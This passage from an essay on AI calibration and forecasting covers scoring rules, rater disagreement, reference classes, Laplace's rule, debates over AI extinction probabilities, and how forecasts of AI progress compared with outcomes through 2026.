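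The calibrated model did much worse on questions unlike those it trained on. Across six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense, its average ECE was 0.21, less than half that of the model trained only for correctness but seven times its own ECE on HotpotQA. It could also give high confidence to several answers to the same question when only one could be true. The ECE of 0.03 therefore describes the model's calibration on questions similar to its training questions, and is weak evidence of how well calibrated it would be on legal questions.

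The researchers also chose how hard the training questions were. In a second experiment they trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems, all of which another model, from Meta, had solved no more than 70% of the time. ECE on mathematics fell from 0.26 under the ordinary reward to 0.10. A model learns little from problems it always solves, so it makes sense to filter out easy ones. But a model can also learn from such a set that problems of this type usually deserve some doubt, and then be too hesitant about easy ones. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so it can't show whether this happened.

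Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, also trained models on HotpotQA with a version of the Brier score, but they scored only the model's confidence, not its answer. They criticize some earlier methods that gave the model a target confidence for each training question. One method set the target to the model's average accuracy on a group of similar questions. If a model got 60% of a group of division problems right, it would learn to state 60% confidence for each of them, even if some were easy and others nearly impossible. This assumes the questions in a group are equivalent, so whoever groups them chooses the reference class for every answer.

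ConfTuner avoids those groups by using only whether each answer was right, but its results still depend on the choice of training questions and the model. With a small Llama model from Meta, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA and from 0.19 to 0.04 on trivia questions. On questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning, it fell only from 0.15 to 0.14. With a Qwen model of similar size, ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.63 to 0.42. Two developers could use the same method and the same source of training questions, report HotpotQA results for different models, and give readers opposite impressions of whether the method works.

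## Questions on which people disagree

An answer key can be wrong, and some questions may have no correct answer to put in one. To find out whether a remark is rude, researchers usually ask several people, called raters or annotators, and treat the most common answer as the right one. Competent raters often disagree, so someone has to decide whether to score a model against the most common answer or against the share of raters who gave each answer.

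Suppose 100 raters judge each of 100 remarks, and for each remark 60 say it is rude and 40 say it isn't. One model answers "rude" with 95% confidence every time, and another does so with 60% confidence.

| Confidence in "rude" | Minus share of majority labels (100%) | Minus share of raters (60%) | Brier score, majority label | Brier score, random rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −5 points | +35 points | 0.0025 | 0.3625 |
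| 60% | −40 points | 0 points | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Suppose 60% of raters choose the same answer to a question. If an AI's confidence in that answer is scored against the majority label, 95% looks about right and 60% looks too low, but against the individual raters' answers, 60% is exactly right and 95% is badly overconfident. A proper scoring rule can't settle which target to use, because a forecaster who knows the split does best by saying 100% if the outcome is the majority label and 60% if it is the answer of a rater picked at random.

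The majority label also depends on the number of raters. If 60% of a large population would call a remark rude, the probability that the majority label is "rude" is 60% with one rater, 68% with five, and 98% with 101. A model that was calibrated on a test with five raters per question could therefore look underconfident on the same questions if the designers used more raters.

### The case against majority labels

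In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that ordinary calibration measures assume each question has one valid label. They imagine a model that knows exactly how raters split on every question, and say that any good measure should count it as perfectly calibrated. Its top answer always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%. But its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree, so expected calibration error (ECE) makes it look underconfident.

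They tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence makes another definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One item pairs a description of an elderly woman making a design on a loom with the statement that she is sewing. Of the raters, 35 chose correct, 31 neither and 34 incorrect. On one part of the dataset, the perfect predictor of the raters had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that matched the majority only 74% of the time, had a better ECE of 0.14. The gap is large partly because the dataset's creators picked items on which no more than three of five earlier raters had agreed.

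The argument depends on what confidence means. If it means the chance of matching the majority label, a model that can predict how the labels split can also predict the majority, so its confidence should be nearly 100%. ECE is then right to penalize lower confidence. Baan and colleagues show that one number can't report both confidence in the majority's answer and the size of the majority, and that people who use ECE on such questions have chosen the first, often without noticing.

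Their main alternative compares the model's probabilities with the raters' split on each question. It adds up the absolute differences and halves the total. A model that gave the sewing item 80%, 10% and 10% would be off by (45 + 21 + 24)/2 = 45 points. This method needs many raters per question. With only one rater and two possible answers, it becomes |p − y|, the distance that rewards exaggeration.

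*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) keeps the majority label but gives mistakes less weight when the vote was close. A mistake on a 10–0 vote counts about seven times as much as one on a 6–4 vote. A model that detected toxic comments had an error rate of 5.3% but a weighted error of only 1.8%, so most of its mistakes were on comments that divided the raters. That is useful to know, but the weighting depends on the assumption that a close vote means low stakes. A site may care a great deal about a comment that four readers in ten find toxic.

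### Calibrating to the raters

Developers often correct a finished model's confidence by temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. Dividing by more than 1 lowers the model's confidence, and dividing by less than 1 raises it. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make a model worse if the developer chooses the number using majority labels.

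In the simplest example, raters agree about two clusters of cases and split 70–30 on a third. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against a random rater's answers from 6.26% to 9.64%. Every case in the third cluster had the same majority label, so the method reduced the error against majority labels by pushing confidence in that cluster towards 100%, although 30% of raters disagreed.

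Their remedy is to fit the correction to the raters' answers. Here are the ECEs against a random rater for two models, one on ChaosNLI and one on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that about 51 people each labelled:

| Correction | Fitted to | ChaosNLI | CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.79% | 4.97% |
| Temperature | Majority labels | 10.55% | 4.29% |
| Dirichlet (more flexible) | Majority labels | 11.55% | 4.46% |
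| Temperature | Majority labels, softened by the model's own average doubt | 4.16% | 1.57% |
| Temperature | One random rater per item | 2.82% | 1.45% |
| Temperature | All raters | 3.22% | 1.51% |
| Dirichlet | All raters | 2.57% | 1.25% |

With majority labels, the more flexible method did slightly worse than the simple one, so the choice of labels mattered more than the choice of method. Using one rater's label per item worked about as well as using every rater's. If people split 60–40 in favor of yes on each of 100 questions, asking one random person about each gives roughly 60 yeses and 40 noes, while taking a majority vote on each gives 100 yeses. A company that collects five votes per question and saves only the winning answer therefore loses information about how people split, which saving one random vote per question would have kept.

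Across four datasets and eight models, the Dirichlet method fitted to all raters cut this error by 55–87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. But two of the datasets, both of skin conditions, used simulated dermatologists whose chance of disagreeing depended only on the consensus diagnosis. They were as likely to disagree about a textbook melanoma as about a doubtful one, so the results on these two datasets can't show whether the corrected confidence is lower for images that real doctors would disagree about.

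### Training on the split

Developers can also train a model from the start on how raters' answers were split. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained the same small language model in different ways on ChaosNLI. One method, label smoothing, takes the majority label and moves a fixed amount of probability to the other answers, whether or not any raters disagreed.

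| Trained on | Accuracy | ECE, majority label | Calibration error, 100 raters | Correlation of model's doubt with raters' disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 76.9% | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.49 |
| Smoothed majority labels (30%) | 77.4% | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.46 |
| The raters' split | 77.8% | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.64 |

So the reversal in the 60–40 example also happens with real models. Whether the model trained on majority labels or the one trained on the split is better calibrated depends on the target. Smoothing brought the model's probabilities closer to the raters' on average, but did not help it identify which questions would divide them. The advantages of training on the split remained when Kohli held back 20 of the 100 raters and tested only on their answers.

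Retraining may not be worth the trouble if the only goal is better-fitting probabilities. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 Instagram comments that five people had rated for the severity of cyberbullying. All five agreed on only 4.1%. A model trained on majority labels had a Brier score of 0.294 against the raters' split, and the researchers estimated that no model could do better than 0.069, because five raters are a small sample. Correcting the finished model's probabilities closed 67% of the gap between those two scores, and also training the model on the split closed 70%.

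Even the model trained on the split was poor at predicting which comments would divide people. Its uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.12 with the raters' disagreement, far below Kohli's 0.64. The tasks differ, but the number of raters may explain part of the gap. Kohli found that disagreement among three raters had a correlation of only 0.44 with disagreement among 100, and that using ten raters raised it to 0.74. Bisharat and colleagues used five raters, so their measure of disagreement was noisy.

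### What a 60–40 split can mean

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) recommend the raters' split as a training target. They also argue that where the uncertainty is genuine, "the annotation distribution is the ground truth". This is plausible for rudeness, which depends at least partly on how people take a remark, but much less so for whether a mole is cancerous, which a biopsy could show. If 60 of 100 dermatologists say "melanoma", 60% is the chance that a random dermatologist would say so. The chance that the mole is a melanoma could be 20% or 95%, and we would need biopsy results from similar cases to find out.

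People can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Ten people asked to name a city in France may give ten correct answers. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that language models were right more often on questions with more correct answers. The usual methods of estimating the models' confidence nevertheless gave lower figures on those questions, because they treated variation among answers as a sign of uncertainty.

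We need to know how reliable the raters are and whether they make the same mistakes before we can use their votes to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and each rater independently has a 60% chance of being right. If the vote is 60–40 for yes, each of the 20 extra yes votes multiplies the odds of yes by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Since 1.5²⁰ is about 3,300, yes is 99.97% likely. But if the 60 all relied on the same mistaken web page, their votes would be very weak evidence.

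A minority of experts can outweigh everyone else. Suppose ten of the 100 raters are specialists who are right 90% of the time, and nine of them say no. The other 90 raters are right 52% of the time, and 59 of them say yes. The vote is 60–40 for yes, but if all the errors are independent, the odds are more than four million to one for no. Those odds are far too high, because specialists who trained on the same textbooks share some errors. In 1979, Dawid and Allan Skene published a well-known method for inferring true labels from votes, and *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that it and its successors assume independent errors. Correlated errors can change which answer is most probable. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) also reports that methods based on weighted majority votes give miscalibrated probabilities, and that temperature scaling fails to fix them.

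Some disagreement is just carelessness. If a share c of raters click yes or no at random, and a share q of the others say yes, the share of yeses will be

(1 − c) × q + c/2

If 20% of raters are careless, a unanimous yes from the rest looks like a 90–10 split, while a real split of 62.5–37.5 looks like 60–40. Carelessness therefore distorts the results most when the other raters agree. An unclear question can produce the same pattern. The near-even split on the woman at the loom could mean that raters understood "sewing" differently, interpreted "definitely" differently, or weren't reading, and it is impossible to tell which from the counts alone.

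Screening raters involves a choice too. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, asked people to identify handwritten and computer-generated digits, and excluded anyone who failed one of three attention checks. Bisharat and colleagues kept every rater, because filtering would have imposed a view about whose judgments were valid. An attention check with an obvious answer seems fairly safe, but removing people because they often disagree with the majority would also remove the experts in the last example.

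Pavlovic and colleagues also show that part of the apparent benefit of using the split among raters can come from correcting bad labels. Their raters changed the majority label on about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the computer-generated ones. One network's accuracy on computer-generated digits that divided the raters rose 4.4 points when it trained on the new majority labels, and another 4.4 when it trained on the split.

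### Whose answers to count

Even careful raters answering a clear question represent only the population they came from. One widely used set of politeness ratings for emails had 506 raters. According to *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), 334 of them were college-educated and 155 were not. Suppose that 70% of the first group and 40% of the second would call a certain email rude. Leaving out the 17 raters in neither group, the target depends on the mix:

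| Raters | College-educated | Call the email rude | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recruited | 68% | 60.5% | Rude |
| Equal numbers | 50% | 55% | Rude |
| Proportions reversed | 32% | 49.5% | Not rude |

Although nobody has changed their mind about the email, a model's 60% estimate goes from almost exactly right to about 10 points too high, and a 95% estimate goes from matching the majority label to being confidently wrong.

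The choice of raters can change many labels even when it barely changes the base rate. Bisharat and colleagues looked at a set of texts that people had rated for irony. Men called 32.3% of them ironic and women 30.4%, yet the majority of men and the majority of women disagreed on 26% of the texts.

Recruiting a representative sample is a reasonable answer if someone specifies which population it should represent. The politeness ratings come from a larger collection that *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) introduced, whose raters were chosen to reflect the US population. Such a sample would suit an American survey better than a chatbot with users in India and Brazil. The raters are a reference class, and choosing them involves the same trade-off between a broad group and one that resembles the person who will use the answer.

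### Three targets for one percentage

Pavlovic and colleagues mention a digit that someone wrote as a 7 but most people would read as a 1. A model could attach three different probabilities to "7", and all of them could be well calibrated. These figures are invented:

| What the probability predicts | Confidence in "7" | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is true | 90% | What the writer meant |
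| A random rater would agree | 30% | The answer of a reader picked at random |
| A given user would agree | 75% | That user's own answer |

A bank processing a cheque needs the first number. A company testing a typeface needs the second, because it wants to know how readers in general will see the digit. Someone leaving a phone number for a friend needs the third, because the friend may be used to the writer's sevens.

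People disagree about whether a remark can be rude regardless of how people judge it. If "rude" means what most members of a community would find rude, then once someone has named the community, whether a remark is rude depends on the raters' answers. Anyone who thinks a remark can be rude even when nearly everyone misses it needs another way to check the model, such as scoring forecasters against one another.

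The third target suits matters of taste, but it can be dangerous for matters of fact. A chatbot could correctly predict a 95% chance that a patient will agree with its answer about a drug dose, even if she agrees only because she already believes the same wrong answer.

Predicting one person's judgment also requires data about that person or similar people. In the email example, the pooled figure is 60.5%, but the right figure is 70% for one group and 40% for the other. Bisharat and colleagues found the same limitation in their irony experiment, where training on the split improved the fit to both men's and women's answers but left the fit to women's answers worse by about as much as before, because the model gave everyone the same probabilities for a given text. They point to methods that model each rater separately or let a designer choose a "jury" whose judgments the model should follow.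 Those methods need several answers from each rater and a record of who gave them, but the cyberbullying data didn't include the raters' identities.

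## Disputes over base rates

People who disagree about the chance of something new, such as an AI solving a famous mathematical problem, often start from different past cases. When raters disagree about a remark, researchers can count their answers, but they can't determine which past cases to use by counting.

### The outside view and the inside view

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished between two kinds of information a forecaster can use, the details of the case at hand and the outcomes of similar cases. Forecasters now say that someone who reasons from the details takes the inside view, and someone who starts from the base rate of similar cases takes the outside view. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people neglect the outcomes of similar cases, and so underestimate how long their projects will take and how much they will cost.

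Kahneman's own example was a textbook that he and some colleagues began writing for Israeli schools in the 1970s. Everyone on the team, including its curriculum expert, expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this when he made his own estimate. The book took eight more years to finish.

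Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner collects similar finished projects, works out how far each one overran its budget, and adds enough to the new budget to give it a chosen chance of being sufficient. Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. In October that year, reviewers applied it to a planned tram line in Edinburgh:

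| Estimate | Cost in 2004 prices |
|---|---|
| The project's own budget | £320 million |
| Reviewers, 50% chance of staying within budget | £357 million |
| Reviewers, 80% chance of staying within budget | £400 million |
| Actual cost | £628 million |

The outside-view estimate of the Edinburgh project's cost was closer than the project's own budget but still far too low, as the reviewers had warned it might be. Their figures came from projects whose planners were ready to build, while the Edinburgh plans were at an earlier stage, when costs are harder to foresee. Everyone agreed that other rail projects were the right comparison, but it still mattered which rail projects were included.

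Simple rules based on the past also did well in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, has now scored the 38 questions with known answers. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that continued the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly.

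### Reference class tennis

Someone who wants to know how long a psychology textbook will take to write can look up the average time for all books, for textbooks or for psychology textbooks. If two people prefer different answers, each can keep proposing the class that favours their own. Critics call this reference class tennis. In arguments about AI, one side says that new technologies almost never destroy the world. The other replies that less intelligent species have often fared badly when more intelligent ones arrived. Both classes have real members, and the philosophers' rules for choosing between classes don't determine which one to use.

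People can dispute which reference class to use for almost any question. Philip Tetlock's example is whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015, which could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Good forecasters still do well on such questions. They receive many of them and learn the answers within months, so those who habitually pick poor classes get poor scores and can learn from them. The freedom to choose a class does much more damage when forecasts aren't scored.

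Kokotajlo (2021) argues in *Taboo “Outside View”* that the term “outside view” makes these disputes worse. His list of things he has heard people call an outside view includes extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He estimates that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. The evidence in favour of the outside view mostly concerns reference classes, so the other methods get credit that this evidence doesn't justify. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He recommends dropping both terms and naming the specific method instead.

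In a critical review below the post, one reader replies that people misuse many useful words, including "truth". Another reader finds the distinction helpful because people use outside views to look for patterns and inside views to look for mechanisms. That seems right as a rough guide to how someone is thinking. But if an AI says that something is unlikely "on the outside view", nobody can check the statement until the AI names the cases it counted.

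### Laplace's rule and the choice of a trial

Some questions are about things that have never happened, so the observed frequency is zero in every class. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a record of this kind. Suppose each trial has the same unknown chance p of success, and we begin by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n failures in a row, a value of p is plausible in proportion to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of success on the next trial is the average of p with those weights:

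∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(n + m + 1)

The rule doesn't define a trial. Suppose it is the start of 2026, no AI has yet solved a Millennium Prize problem, and we want the chance that one will do so this year. (These are seven famous mathematical problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each.)

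| What counts as a trial | Failures so far | Chance in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A year since AI research got its name, in 1956 | 70 | 1.4% |
| A year since the prizes began, in 2000 | 26 | 3.6% |
| A full year since the release of ChatGPT | 3 | 20% |
| A unit of computing spent on mathematics, if 2026 uses as much as all earlier years together | n | about 50% |

All four rows use the same rule and the same record of failure. The last row is much higher because the effort is growing. If a year contains as many attempts as all previous years combined, a long history of failure is weak evidence about that year.

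Laplace's rule also gives absurd answers near the beginning. It would have given AI researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of complete success in their first year, and a 91% chance within ten. Tom Davidson's report *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) deals with this by choosing the chance of success on the first trial, f, instead of accepting one half. The chance on the next trial after n failures is then

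1/(n + 1/f)

With f at 1 in 300, the first row of the table falls from 1.4% to 0.27% and the third from 20% to 0.33%. The starting date now hardly matters, which removes one source of argument. But the answer depends heavily on f. Davidson looked for a suitable value in several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that scientists were seriously trying to build and notable mathematical conjectures. He also compared different kinds of trial, such as calendar years, amounts of research and amounts of computing. His method makes each choice visible, so people can disagree about f or the kind of trial instead of a single final number.

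A good understanding of what causes an event can override an estimate based on counting past cases. Laplace applied his rule of succession to whether the sun would rise tomorrow, then added that anyone who understood what makes the sun rise should be far more confident than the rule allowed.

### Are probabilities of AI catastrophe too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that neither a count nor a theory can support a probability of human extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue as follows:

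1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability owes them a justification for it.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability by past frequencies, by a theory, or by personal judgment backed by a good record.
3. Frequencies need a reference class. People have proposed extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these tells us whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
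4. We have no adequate theory either. Asteroids are different, because physics and thousands of small impacts let us estimate how often large ones occur.
5. Personal judgments vary too much. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%.
6. A good record can't show whose judgment to trust, because no forecaster has been tested on anything similar and ordinary scores barely register exaggerated tiny risks.
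7. So these probabilities shouldn't guide policy.

They concede that every choice of class involves some intuition, so the third premise is a matter of degree, but it is still hard to dispute. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that a count of deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk, but only from current AI.

The sixth premise rests partly on a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. A second also knows them but never gives a forecast below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, we would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster ahead on the log score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

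These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both scores in much the same way, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the log score. If every event had a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. It is even easier to detect a forecaster who gives 1% to events with a true probability of one in a million. If she does this for 300 unrelated events and none happens, we have good reason to doubt her, since a calibrated forecaster would see that only 5% of the time. So it is possible to detect exaggerated small risks, but we don't have 300 unrelated events that resemble the end of humanity. This shortage of similar cases is the real support for the sixth premise.

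Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. They reasonably point out that people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. Their other reason is weaker. They say that a forecaster with a range of estimates should report the high end because the log score penalizes underestimates heavily. But under a proper scoring rule, she does best by reporting the average of her estimates, as they acknowledge in a footnote. If she thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally plausible, the average is 0.37%. That is nearly four times the middle value, but it is the correct probability for someone with her beliefs.

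Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development and say that these would probably increase the risk. A reader's comment below their essay challenges this conclusion, since it is hard to see how they know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Their best reply is their first premise, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people. That premise is a political principle, and someone who thinks governments should prevent disasters even on weak evidence can reject it without disputing anything Narayanan and Kapoor say about forecasting.

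### Alexander's defence

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) argues that a number is just a clearer way to say "unlikely". A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance of a Mars landing than for a 25% chance, though both are unlikely. Alexander also argues that the number doesn't have to show how much its author knows. We can give heads a 50% chance if we know a coin is fair, or if we know it is biased but don't know which way. If we want to know how much evidence someone has, we can ask.

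Alexander's strongest argument is that good forecasters produce useful numbers. When the forecasting team Samotsvety says that a president has a 17% chance of being impeached, an oil trader will do better over time by acting on the team's numbers than on random ones. Alexander sees no reason not to call such numbers probabilities. He admits that people should hold their probabilities about AI more lightly, but still thinks a number is the best way to state a lightly held opinion.

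He adds that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* attacks this claim, which is the weakest part of his case. As in Dawid's example of the two tossed coins, the answer depends on how someone lists the possibilities. It is 50% if they are "destroys the world" and "doesn't", but 25% if they are "destroys it", "damages it", "improves it" and "changes little". Little else in his defence depends on this claim, since he goes on to say that we do know relevant things, such as how rarely technologies destroy the world.

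Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him that unique events can have probabilities, but they disagree with him about whether success at forecasting elections and impeachments is a reason to trust the same people about AI. The 2022 tournament provides some evidence for their side. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views about long-term risks, so choosing the most accurate forecasters wouldn't have told anyone which risk estimate to believe. A link could still appear when more questions resolve in 2030.

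Both sides can be right about their main point. A forecaster may state a 5% chance of catastrophe to summarize honestly what she thinks, and a minister may still want better grounds before banning something. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, similarly accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use ways of describing uncertainty that don't require a probability.

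### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Narayanan and Kapoor do approve of forecasting AI milestones, because those forecasts can build up a record. That record is now long enough to examine. These are the probabilities that the tournament's participants gave in 2022 to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
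| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off. AI's progress in mathematics continued to surprise people. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

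In summer 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year (Alexander, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, sometimes break down. About 10,000 AI agents had found it within 88 hours (Semafor, *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). Superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the problems by the end of the year. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the pattern of the prime numbers. Independent mathematicians then confirmed all 17 million lines with several proof-checking programs (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

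Whether a forecast counts as a miss can depend on the question's resolution criteria. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he forecast whether AI would help solve a Millennium problem. The question required recognition from the Clay Institute, which waits at least two years after publication, so he gave only 2% for 2027. That forecast will probably be right, even though AI helped prove two of the problems in 2026. He gave 40% for 2030, while the median superforecaster gave 20.5%.

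Mayland also had to choose a base rate. His interviewer suggested one solution every 25 years, because mathematicians had solved one problem since the prizes began. Mayland preferred one in about 100 years, because the problems are much older than the prizes. A remark by the head of Google DeepMind that the company might be a year and a half from solving one influenced him more than either figure. The remark was inside information about this particular attempt, and it moved his forecast in the right direction.

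### One miss and many

Even a calibrated forecaster will see some of her 5% events happen, so one miss proves little, though it is some evidence of poor calibration. Suppose these forecasters are either calibrated or so slow to expect AI progress that the events they put at 5% happen 30% of the time. The Navier–Stokes proof was six times as likely under the second hypothesis, so someone who had given that hypothesis a 10% chance should raise it to 40%.

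The Riemann proof adds more evidence. If one calibrated group had made both forecasts, it would have put the probability of both events at 0.05 × 0.10, or 1 in 200. We can multiply the numbers even though the two proofs have causes in common, because the forecasters already knew about the first proof when they gave 10% to the second and could have allowed for whatever made the first possible. But people are discussing these two questions because the answers were surprising. If forecasters had answered 100 such pairs, there would be about a 39% chance of at least one double miss this bad.

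We can't multiply the superforecasters' four probabilities from 2022 in the same way. The product is about 1 in 32,000, which would be devastating. But they made all four forecasts at the same time, and one development, the rapid improvement of language models, could have caused all four results. If the results were certain to come together or not at all, a calibrated group could have given them a joint probability as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four. Statisticians have a rough formula for this. If n errors each have a correlation of r with one another, their average is about as informative as the average of

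n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.8, four misses are worth about 1.2. With a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred are worth only about two.

This matters for Todd's long list of forecasts that were too slow. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. His forecast for a programming test was also far too low, and superforecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. Todd attributes his own errors mainly to how he handled a change in trend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That single judgment could make his forecasts wrong on every test where scores rise with general AI progress.

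Misses from different years are better evidence of a lasting bias. Forecasters underestimated the pace of progress in 2022, 2025 and twice in 2026, and by the later dates they had seen at least some of the earlier results. If they had learned fully from their mistakes, they should sometimes have overestimated it. Todd says his own forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his assumptions at the end of 2025.

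The direction of the bias is less clear. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggested that people who practise on short-term questions learn to expect little change, which could make their longer-term forecasts worse. But the participants in the 2022 tournament expected too much change in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. A forecaster who responded to the AI results by expecting every technology to move faster would have done even worse on this question.

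The verdict also depends on which predictions are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public claims about AI, and only one of the five it had settled by September had come true. The failures included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast, a year too early, that gave a 60% chance of one of OpenAI's reasoning models solving a Millennium problem in 2025. Todd points out that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The evidence that forecasters underestimated AI is strong for technical tests and mathematics, but much weaker for its effects on the wider economy.

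### What to ask of an AI forecaster

Suppose someone asks an AI whether AI will solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2027. A grader could fairly expect the AI to say what would count as a solution. A proof that passes a computer check in 2027 would count under one definition, but not under one that requires the Clay Institute's recognition, which couldn't come until at least 2029. The AI should give a probability for each definition.

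The grader could also ask for estimates under several reference classes, with the cases in each and the weight the AI gives it. At the start of 2026, for instance, an AI might have given the four rows of the Laplace table weights of 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%. Its overall probability would then have been

0.2 × 1.4% + 0.4 × 3.6% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 13%

The two classes with the highest estimates account for 11 of those 13 points. A reader who disagrees can see where to object, and might argue that computing power deserves more weight than 10%. The weights also make some inconsistencies visible. An AI that said 5% overall couldn't also claim to take the computing estimate seriously, because a 10% weight on that estimate alone would contribute all 5 points.

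An AI can always invent weights for its reference classes to fit a number it has already chosen, so the grader should record the estimate from each class and see which classes do well over many questions. The grader should also name any required classes in advance, because it would be unfair to blame the AI, once the answer is known, for not using the class that happened to fit. The grader should set a simple rule for the AI to beat at the same time, such as continuing the current trend.

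The grader should count questions with a common cause together. If an AI gives low probabilities to 50 benchmark results and one new model achieves all of them, the AI has made something closer to one large mistake than 50. Likewise, if it gives high probabilities to all 50 and they all come true, that is closer to one success than 50. Asking about hydrogen prices, elections and employment as well, over several years, would reveal much more about its judgment than asking about another 50 benchmarks.

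## Scoring confidence when no outcome will arrive

Someone testing an AI's forecasts of benchmark results or elections can wait for the results, but waiting doesn't help with some questions. An AI might have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and hardly anyone asking today will live to score the answer. It might have to estimate how many lives a mask mandate would have saved in a country that never imposed one. Or it might have to judge whether a post is misinformation when people don't agree on what would settle that.

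Rewarding accuracy can make forecasts of a disaster worse. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) describes an expert estimating the chance that a firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm pays for accuracy only after the quarter ends, she can collect only if it survives, so she does best by reporting a zero chance of bankruptcy.

### Checking a few answers at random

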